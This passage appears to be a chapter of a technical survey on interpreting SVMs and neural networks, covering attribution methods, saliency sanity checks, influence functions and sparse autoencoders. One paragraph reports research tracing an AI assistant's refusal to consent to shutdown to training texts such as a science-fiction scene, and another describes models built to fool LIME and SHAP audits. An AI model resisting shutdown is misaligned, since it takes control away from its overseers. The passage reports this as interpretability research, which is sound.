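Superposition does not arise in a standard kernel SVM, because it has no hidden neurons and learns no internal features. Hundreds of support vectors may each contribute a little to its output, but there are no mixed meanings to separate. For the same reason, a researcher will not find anything like InceptionV1's car detector inside it.

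## Can scoring the inputs explain a single decision?

A rejected borrower wants to know which facts in their application led to the refusal, and does not need to understand the bank's whole model. Attribution methods give each input variable a score meant to show how much it contributed to one output. In a linear model, each variable adds its weight multiplied by its value, so the scores are easy to choose. When variables interact, there is no single obvious way to divide the output among them, and methods differ in how they do it.

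### Methods that need only outputs

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple surrogate near one input. The computer makes many altered copies z of the input x, runs the model on each, and finds the linear function g(z) = v·z + c that minimizes

Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + λ‖v‖²

Here π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble x. The weights in v are the scores, and λ sets a penalty that keeps them small.

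SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the variables in a set S keep their values from x and the others take values from a background set of examples. SHAP adds the variables to S one at a time, records how much each one changes v(S), and averages over every possible order. With d variables, the score of variable j is

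φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. The scores always add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output. Twenty variables have more than a million possible sets, so software usually tries only a sample.

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input instead of scores. It is the closest input x′ that would get the opposite decision:

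minimize ‖x′ − x‖, where f(x′) and f(x) have opposite signs

The EU Court of Justice suggested telling credit applicants what changes in their data would have led to a different decision. To be useful, a search for such changes has to rule out those nobody can make, such as becoming younger. Several changes may reverse the same decision, so an applicant may need to see more than one.

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches only require running the model on chosen inputs. This means they work on both SVMs and neural networks, even if the owner keeps the weights secret.

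### Methods that use the model's formula

The gradient method scores each variable by its slope, ∂f/∂xⱼ, which is how fast the output changes as that variable increases. Some engineers multiply the slope by the variable's value. Either version can mislead when the output has leveled off, because the slope is then close to zero even for a variable that mattered. Integrated gradients, from 2017, instead averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input:

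IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄). Gradients exist for most networks and for SVMs with the usual kernels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, needs a model with layers. It starts with the output and works backwards. Each neuron passes its relevance Rⱼ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

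Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight from i to j. The process ends when the relevance reaches the input variables. In the basic version, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Engineers often modify the rule slightly, because contributions of opposite sign can nearly cancel and leave a denominator close to zero.

### Two models with the same scores

At the input (+1, −1), both of the "exclusive or" models output +1. To calculate the SHAP scores, take the four cases, all equally likely, as the background. With neither variable fixed, the average output is 0. If we fix only x₁ at +1, x₂ is equally likely to match it or differ, so the average is still 0. The same happens if we fix only x₂ at −1. Fixing both gives an output of 1. Whichever variable comes last therefore gets the whole increase, and each comes last in one of the two possible orders:

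φ₁ = φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5

SHAP gives the SVM and the network the same scores because it runs both models only on the four cases, where their outputs are identical. So the scores cannot show that the SVM multiplies the two inputs (−x₁x₂) while the network computes the gap between them.

The other methods give these results at the same input:

| Method | SVM | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
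| LIME, with copies very close to x and no penalty | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| SHAP, with the four cases as background | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SHAP, with only (0, 0) as background | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, from (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| LRP, ignoring the offset | No layers to use | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Nearest point on the boundary | (0, −1) or (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |

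The gradient gives x₂ a score of −1, while SHAP gives it +0.5. Both are correct because they measure different things. The gradient is negative because increasing x₂ from −1 would lower the output. The SHAP score is positive because the present value of x₂, in combination with x₁, makes the output higher than average. Someone who increased x₂ because of its positive SHAP score would move the output towards the opposite decision.

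The nearest boundary points do distinguish the models, because the two boundaries run in different places.

### Passing relevance through a kernel SVM

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, rewrote the SVM with a Gaussian kernel as a network, so that LRP would have layers to use. Let P(x) be the sum of the weighted similarities to the positive support vectors, and N(x) the same sum for the negative ones. Leaving the offset aside, the SVM outputs P(x) − N(x). The network outputs

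g(x) = (1/γ) ln(P(x)/N(x))

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This is positive exactly when P(x) is larger than N(x), so both versions make the same decisions.

Three layers are enough to compute g(x). The first has a neuron for every pair of one positive support vector uᵢ and one negative support vector uⱼ:

zᵢⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖² − ‖x − uᵢ‖² + (1/γ) ln(aᵢ/aⱼ)

The squares of x cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the input variables. The next layer takes a smoothed maximum over the positive support vectors, and the last takes a smoothed minimum over the negative ones.

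An SVM with one input variable shows why this helps. Suppose it has a positive support vector at 1 and a negative one at −1, with equal weights and γ = 1. It assigns every positive x to the positive class, but its output is highest near x = 1 and then falls towards zero. At x = 2 the slope is −0.74, so a gradient method would indicate that increasing x counts against the positive class. The rewritten output is g(x) = 4x, which rises everywhere.

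LRP then divides g(x) among the pairs of support vectors, giving most of it to the dominant pairs, and divides each pair's share among the input variables. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the SVM twice.

To test the scores, Bley and colleagues removed variables from each case in order of importance and recorded when the SVM's decision changed. The better the scores, the sooner the decision should change. Their method ranked first on six of 11 data sets and second on two. SHAP did slightly better on three. The researchers had limited SHAP to ten random orders per case, so a longer run might have improved its results.

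They also applied the method to an SVM that predicts the quality of white wine from chemical measurements. In wines low in chloride, a moderate amount of sugar raised the predicted quality most, but in wines high in chloride, more sugar steadily lowered it, so no single weight for sugar could represent both patterns.

*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) converts SVMs with linear, polynomial, sigmoid and Gaussian kernels into neural networks to check how well their decisions withstand small changes to the input.

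### Recognizing horses by a copyright tag

The best-known success of relevance scores comes from a comparison between an SVM and a deep network. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) began the comparison, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) extended it. (Sebastian Bach later changed his surname to Lapuschkin.) The second title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

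The researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. For the SVM, software described small patches of each photograph, compared them with 256 typical patterns learned from the training images, and summarized the differences in a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector. It computed a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas of the photograph, and a linear SVM classified the photograph from the combined list rather than from its pixels. The network had already learned to classify the much larger ImageNet collection, and the researchers continued its training on PASCAL VOC photographs from 2012.

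They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a model ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. Across all 20 classes, the network scored 72.1% and the SVM 60.0%, but their scores for horses were almost equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%. Anyone who looked only at the horse scores would have judged the models equally good at recognizing horses.

In the LRP heatmaps, the network's relevance was mostly on the horse and rider. On some photographs, though, the SVM's relevance was mostly in the bottom-left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which the creators hadn't noticed when they compiled the benchmark.

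The researchers then erased the tag from a picture of a horse. The SVM no longer detected the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the SVM detected no horse in it until they added the tag. As with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, the edits confirmed the cause suggested by the heatmap.

The SVM relied on surroundings for other classes too, recognizing boats mainly by the water below them. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against a boat and labeled the picture "aeroplane". The neural network still found evidence for a boat in the wreck's outline.

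Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar ones. For the SVM's horse photographs, it found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other signs of riding events. The program also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which used padding as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at their edges, and for aeroplanes this usually added a strip of plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

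The comparison does not prove that SVMs are more prone to shortcuts than networks, because the two models had different training data. Bach and colleagues thought the SVM used surroundings to make up for its lack of depth. Lapuschkin and colleagues also pointed to ImageNet, where the network had learned what horse-like animals look like from varied photographs that included several classes of them. The eight separate areas may also have contributed by making it easy for the SVM to single out one corner.

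### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

A heatmap can look convincing simply because it outlines the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether common heatmap methods depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so a heatmap that reflects real learning should look different for them than for a network trained on the correct labels.

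When the researchers randomized the network's layers, the heatmaps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomized.

As researchers randomized a network's layers, the pattern of positive and negative scores from integrated gradients and gradient multiplied by input broke down almost immediately, but a bird's outline remained visible even after many layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the bird's shape shows through whatever the network does. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar pictures.

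LRP has the same weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its heatmaps still show a bird after several blocks of the network are given random weights, while those from a modified version of LRP lose much of the bird's outline. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods with an unmodified gradient calculation do respond to random weights.

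Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of pictures could explain the failures. If a digit is the only thing in an image, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so similar heatmaps would be correct. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only one of several objects. In one task, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Some of LRP's developers also criticized the checks, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022).

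Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that guided backpropagation does not ignore the network entirely. But on ordinary photographs, an engineer could get the same heatmap from a working network and a broken one, so the method would be little use for finding faults. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that passing these checks is weak evidence in a method's favor, since a method can respond to every weight and still give the wrong scores.

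### Disagreement and deception

Methods that pass can still contradict one another, as the gradient and SHAP do for x₂ in "exclusive or". In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but methods that agree can all be wrong.

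Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the tests in use are not equivalent. One removes the highest-scoring variables and measures how far the output falls. Another checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. Methods like SHAP and integrated gradients pass this second test by definition.

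A model's owner may also want the explanation to be wrong. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that models can be built to mislead both methods. Both methods run a model on artificial inputs, so their scores depend partly on how it treats cases that never occur in practice. An auditor who suspects the owner should not rely on these scores alone.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some disagreement is unavoidable when input variables are correlated. If two variables carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from model to model, unless it leaves the two unranked. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. The problem is more serious for scientists than for borrowers, as it was with the different rules that ALBA extracted from two similarly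 accurate SVMs.

### A positive score does not mean that more would help

Borrowers may still misread a correct score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that, like SHAP and integrated gradients, have two properties. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a background. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function.

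Suppose a model computes credit scores from monthly income alone. An applicant who earns €2,000 scores 0.5, and the average over all applicants is 0.7. By completeness, the attribution for income must be 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. This is true whether the score rises or falls just above €2,000, so the applicant cannot learn from the attribution whether earning more would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same problem arises with many variables. If a family of models is flexible enough, then for any behavior near the input, such as rising or falling, and any attribution for one variable, it contains a model with both. Suppose a user relies on the attribution to decide whether the output would rise. The rate of correct answers they can guarantee when it would rise, plus the rate they can guarantee when it would not, is at most 100%, which tossing a coin also achieves.

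The theorem requires a background that includes cases some distance from the input, and a model that is flexible enough, as neural networks of moderate size are. It does not apply when researchers know that the model is linear. It also does not apply to the plain gradient for very small changes to the input, because the gradient measures the slope directly.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the methods do better on networks trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of eight public data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to predict whether increasing a variable would raise the output, and whether small changes in it mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was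 close to guessing.

An alternative is to run the model on many changed inputs and look at the results. For example, an engineer may want to know whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of the specified effects without false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels, so this would be impractical for a whole photograph.

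SHAP scores still divide the difference between one case and the average according to a stated rule, and the theorem does not make them false. But researchers have mistakenly read them as predictions about what would happen if a variable changed, even in serious applications. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival.

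More recent evidence also suggests that SHAP is better at measuring the size of an effect than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 learned features inside a language model instead of to its raw inputs, then altered the features and measured the effects. The size of the scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28. For direction, SHAP's correlation was indistinguishable from zero, while the weights of a simple linear classifier reached 0.41.

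### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will match by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

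Its experiments use probes, which are classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes used activations from BERT, a language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another experiment, probes estimated the locations of places from their names. Probes on the last layers of a trained model clearly beat those on random copies, so the comparison with random networks does not rule out every finding.

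For input scores, the paper relies on earlier work, including that of Adebayo and Bilodeau and their colleagues. Its new contribution is a general test. A researcher chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, such as the correlation between the scores and the effects of really changing the inputs. They calculate it for the trained network and for B random networks, and then find

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

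A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Beating random networks is a weak test of an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. Suppose a network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is active. Switching off either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" therefore fit these results equally well. Researchers need further tests to tell that both neurons matter, such as forcing one on while the input is zero.

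The paper answers several objections. Some researchers expect better methods to solve the problem, but the paper notes that many improvements so far have been statistical controls, such as comparisons with random baselines. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but A and B are equally simple. Others would judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task. The paper accepts this goal but argues that a test of usefulness without a control can also produce false successes.

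That last reply is right about general claims, such as that a method finds the important pixels in most photographs, but narrow claims need less support. An engineer who erases a copyright tag and sees the SVM stop detecting the horse knows that the tag affected that decision, whichever full explanation of the SVM is correct.

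## Can a decision be traced to the training examples behind it?

An explanation can point to training examples instead of input variables. A doctor may find it more useful to know which earlier patients a new patient resembles than to see a score for each measurement. A kernel SVM already computes its output as a weighted vote of training examples, called support vectors.

Suppose three patients took 1, 2 and 3 mg of a drug, and only the one who took 2 mg recovered. An SVM with the kernel exp(−(x − z)²) and a large C keeps all three as support vectors, with an offset of −0.635. A new patient takes 2.4 mg.

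| Earlier patient | Recovered? | Weight | Similarity to new patient | Vote | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | No | 1.293 | 0.141 | −0.182 | 6% |
| 2 mg | Yes | 2.586 | 0.852 | +2.204 | 67% |
| 3 mg | No | 1.293 | 0.698 | −0.902 | 27% |

The votes and the offset add up to +0.485, so the SVM predicts recovery, mainly because 2.4 mg is close to 2 mg. A doctor can look up all three patients and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

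Tracing a decision to its support vectors stops working when there are too many of them. If 5,000 have votes of similar size, any ten account for only about 0.2% of the total. It also fails when people can't picture the similarity measure. Anyone can compare two doses, but the degree 7 kernel for postal digits compares images through products of seven pixels, which may not match what looks similar to a person. Support vectors can also be poor illustrations, because many are borderline or mislabeled cases.

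Even in the small example, a patient's vote does not measure how much that patient changed the output. The 1 mg patient's vote counts against recovery, yet the output falls to 0.244 if we remove that patient and retrain. This happens because the other two weights both become 1.582 and the offset becomes zero, and together these changes outweigh the lost vote. An example's effect depends on how training would have gone without it, which the votes don't show because they only describe how the finished SVM calculates its output.

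### Can a network be written as a kernel machine?

A network doesn't store its training examples, but they determined its weights. When gradient descent takes a small step on one example x′, the output for another input x changes in proportion to

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. This inner product is called the tangent kernel, and under it two inputs are similar if training on one also changes the output for the other. In the "exclusive or" network, (+1, −1) has a similarity of 8 to itself and 1 to (−1, +1).

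The tangent kernel normally changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. In a very wide network, though, each weight barely has to move, so the kernel hardly changes. In the limit of infinite width it stays constant and is called the neural tangent kernel. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) proves that an infinitely wide network trained with an SVM's hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer's weights reaches the same solution as an SVM that uses this kernel. The two models must start with the same outputs, and their outputs then agree throughout training. For a network of finite width m, the bound on the difference between their outputs shrinks in proportion to ln(m)/√m. When the researchers trained both models on 128 images of handwritten zeros and ones, the outputs agreed more closely as the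 network became wider.

This result makes an infinitely wide network only as readable as a kernel SVM, which is still hard to read. It also leaves out much of what makes ordinary networks useful, because the kernel is a fixed formula and training can't add features to it, such as a car detector. With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, for example, the neural tangent kernel depends only on the lengths of the two input lists and the angle between them.

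Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a broader claim that covers networks of any width. If the training steps are very small, the final output is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, where K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The path kernel K adds up the tangent kernel over training, and b is the output for x before training. In the derivation, ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for example xᵢ. At each moment, the output for x changes at the rate −Σ ℓᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ), so adding up each example's term over training gives its total contribution. Domingos then divides each contribution by K(x, xᵢ) to get aᵢ. He argues that this result makes networks much easier to interpret, because their weights are a superposition of training examples. He also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations of data.

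The formula resembles an SVM's, except that its weights aᵢ depend on the new input x, as Domingos acknowledges. Suppose training has two stages of equal length, and the loss slope for one training example is −1 in the first stage and −0.1 in the second. New input A has a tangent-kernel similarity to that example of 1 in the first stage and 0 in the second, while new input B has 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both inputs have the same path-kernel similarity to the example, but the example's weight is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. In an SVM, the 2 mg patient's weight is 2.586 for every new patient.

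Chen and colleagues derived a version with fixed weights by moving the loss slope into the kernel. But their kernel is generally not symmetric, as a true kernel must be, so x can be more similar to x′ than x′ is to x. According to *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), whether path-kernel models form a broader class than kernel machines is still under discussion.

The similarity measure is also less fixed in a network than in an SVM. The rescaling of the "exclusive or" network leaves every output unchanged but raises the similarity of (+1, −1) to itself from 8 to 17.75. Training changes weights far more than this, and it gave InceptionV1 detectors for curves and cars that were absent from its random starting weights. Domingos's sum correctly records how the examples moved an output during training, but it doesn't show that networks merely compare new cases with old ones in a fixed way. Like an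 SVM's votes, it also doesn't show what would have happened without a particular example.

### Estimating the effect of removing an example

The direct way to find that out is to remove the example and retrain, which is too expensive to repeat for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical method that estimates the result without retraining. If a model has n training examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test case by about

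(1/n) ∇L(test)·H⁻¹∇L(z)

The gradients are again taken with respect to the weights. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more effect to directions in which changing the weights raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. A positive result means that z helped, because removing it would raise the test loss.

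The simplest model is a single number θ fitted to the data 2, 4 and 9 with a loss of ½(θ − z)². The best θ is their average, 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the method predicts that removing the 9 would change θ by −4/3, to 3.67. The true answer is 3, the average of 2 and 4. The estimate is poor because one example out of three is a large part of the data. With 1,000 examples, the predicted change would be 0.1% too small.

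Koh and Liang tested the method on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained the classifier each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. Some training images increased the loss on the test image even though they had the same label, which a search for similar-looking images would have missed. They also tested a neural network, but continued training from its finished weights instead of retraining it from scratch.

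The mathematics assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that for networks the method instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This function roughly describes how the finished network would adjust to a change in the data while staying close to its present state, so it can miss the different path a new training run would take.

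### Influence in language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023). In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts were related to the reply mainly by shared words. One was a news article about a coalition government with no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

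This suggests that the larger model drew on a theme, not just a phrase. But many texts influenced the reply, so the scene with Hal did not produce it by itself. The researchers searched only part of the training data and left out the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also checked their estimates against the response function rather than retrained models.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested predictions by removing many random sets of 1% of the training data, retraining each time, and measuring the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 is chance. On a model fine-tuned from Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, earlier methods including EK-FAC did no better than chance. On a small image network, the best earlier method reached 0.25.

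Their own method, MAGIC, reached 0.97 and 0.96 on the same tasks. It treats each training example's weight as an adjustable number and applies the chain rule backwards through every step of training. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight, without assuming that training reached a minimum. The predictions are for a single run with fixed starting weights and data order, which is harder for the earlier methods than predicting the average of many runs.

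Explaining one output with MAGIC takes as much computation as three to five training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to share that computation among 500 outputs. Running MAGIC separately for each output gave correlations of 0.91 on images and 0.995 on a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters. The shared method, with a tenth as many passes through training, reached only 0.34 on images and 0.39 on the language model.

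The high scores for language models come from fine-tuning, a short final stage of training. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the gradient grew by at least 0.4% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of MAGIC's scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size prevented the overflow, but the correlations were still only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise found that the error of related methods depends on the length of training and the size of its steps.

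Accurate scores for one training run may not apply to another. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. The kinds of text that mattered were much more stable. A model solved none of 200 test problems when all the worked examples were deleted from its training data, but 148 when the same amount of random text was deleted instead. However, the worked examples also had the same format as the test. Still, it may be possible to say what kind of text a model learned a skill from, even if the most influential documents differ from run to run.

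### Do influential examples contain the answer?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences that had a certain property. They kept the questions that only the model trained with those sentences answered correctly, then checked how many of the ten training sentences that most influenced each answer had the property. For phrases like "there are few cars", the share reached 86%. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", it was at most 30%, although a simple word search found relevant sentences every time. For facts it was at most 35%, though people who trace a fact to its source usually expect to find a document that states it.

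For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, many of the influential sentences mentioned only Paris or only France. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model may learn a fact partly from sentences that don't state it. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* supports this for grammar, because it found that removing influential sentences without the target pattern reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences.

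In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this ambiguity by teaching a language model invented facts, so that only known documents could have supplied the answers. When one document stated each fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were correct, while word search remained accurate.

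Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss, which multiplies the gradient for each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned the answer so well that p is 0.99, the most relevant word keeps only 1% of its gradient, and the rest of the document outweighs it. They removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. On average across their tests, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

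On a separate set of facts, the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Deleting the documents EK-FAC chose lowered accuracy by 46% with both changes, compared with 30% before them. Counting only ten words made little difference in this test, and the best number of words varied between tasks. An engineer who doesn't already know the right documents has no reliable way to choose that number.

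## Can a network be broken into parts that people understand?

Tracing an output to training texts can show where a model learned something, but not how it works out an answer. To learn that, researchers try to divide the network into parts, find out what each part does, and test their conclusions. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. Because of superposition, most methods look for directions in a layer's activation space instead of studying single neurons.

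*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to look for parts of a network that people can understand. Researchers can start with a concept and look for the part of the network that represents it, or they can divide up the network and then work out what the parts mean.

### Probes

A probe starts with a concept. To find out whether a language model represents harmful intent, for example, a researcher collects messages that people have labeled as harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits a simple classifier to these activations:

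p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + c)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the message is harmful, and training sets the direction v and the offset c. If the probe classifies new messages well, the layer contains information about harmful intent, and v is a direction that reveals it.

The network may not use the information that a probe finds. Suppose a layer has two neurons that copy the inputs x₁ and x₂, and the output depends only on the first. A probe with v = (0, 1) recovers x₂ exactly, but changing x₂ never changes the output. To show that a direction matters, researchers have to change the activations along it and check whether the output changes. Even this test can mislead, because a probe is a linear model and some of its weights may only cancel noise, as in the brain scans that Haufe and colleagues discussed.

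Probes also find only what somebody has thought to look for and can label. They would not have revealed InceptionV1's unexpected neurons for blurred backgrounds.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a second, much smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

a = ReLU(Eh + c), h′ = Da + d

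Each column of D is the direction of one dictionary item, and a lists how strongly each item is active. E, c and d are also learned. With the columns of D fixed at length 1, training minimizes

‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalizes differences between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so most items stay at zero on any given input. A larger λ gives shorter but less accurate descriptions. The dictionary has more items than the layer has neurons because it is meant to recover learned features that share neurons.

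The pentagon from the superposition experiment shows that this penalty relies on features rarely occurring together. Suppose the dictionary contains the network's own five directions. If only feature 1 is present, item 1 alone reconstructs the activations. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The autoencoder could then use items 1 and 3, with a penalty of 2λ, or item 2 alone, with a penalty of 0.62λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training favors item 2, which is the wrong feature. At 90% sparsity, item 2 is still a reasonable guess, because feature 2 occurs alone nine times as often as features 1 and 3 occur as a pair.

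In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the AI company Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable items from a one-layer transformer. Dictionaries for later models have had millions of items. Researchers usually call these items "features", in the hope that they match what the network has learned.

The items come without names, so a person or a language model labels each item by reading the texts on which that item is most active and describing what those texts have in common. A language model can then test the description by using it to predict where the item will be active in other texts.

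A convincing label can still be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can find plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions. In one study of BERT, people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

### How good are the dictionaries?

An engineer can test a dictionary by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and letting the model continue. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million items inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. They also report that reconstructions lowered the performance of the small version of GPT-2 by 10% when the autoencoder had trained on data for the task in question, and by 40% when it had trained on general text.

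A larger dictionary reduces the error, but a dictionary with one item for every input would reconstruct all the activations without explaining them. The dictionaries also seem to miss something systematic, because a linear formula can predict much of the errors' size and direction from the original activations.

The items also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights and its training data. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights shared only about 30% of their items. Each had about 131,000 items, and both were trained on the same data from the same layer of the model Llama 3 8B. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on general text usually lack good items for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat conversations have them.

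These differences don't prove that the items are meaningless, because a model may have learned more features than the dictionary has room for, and two runs could then each find a different selection of real features. But nobody can treat a single dictionary as the list of the network's parts.

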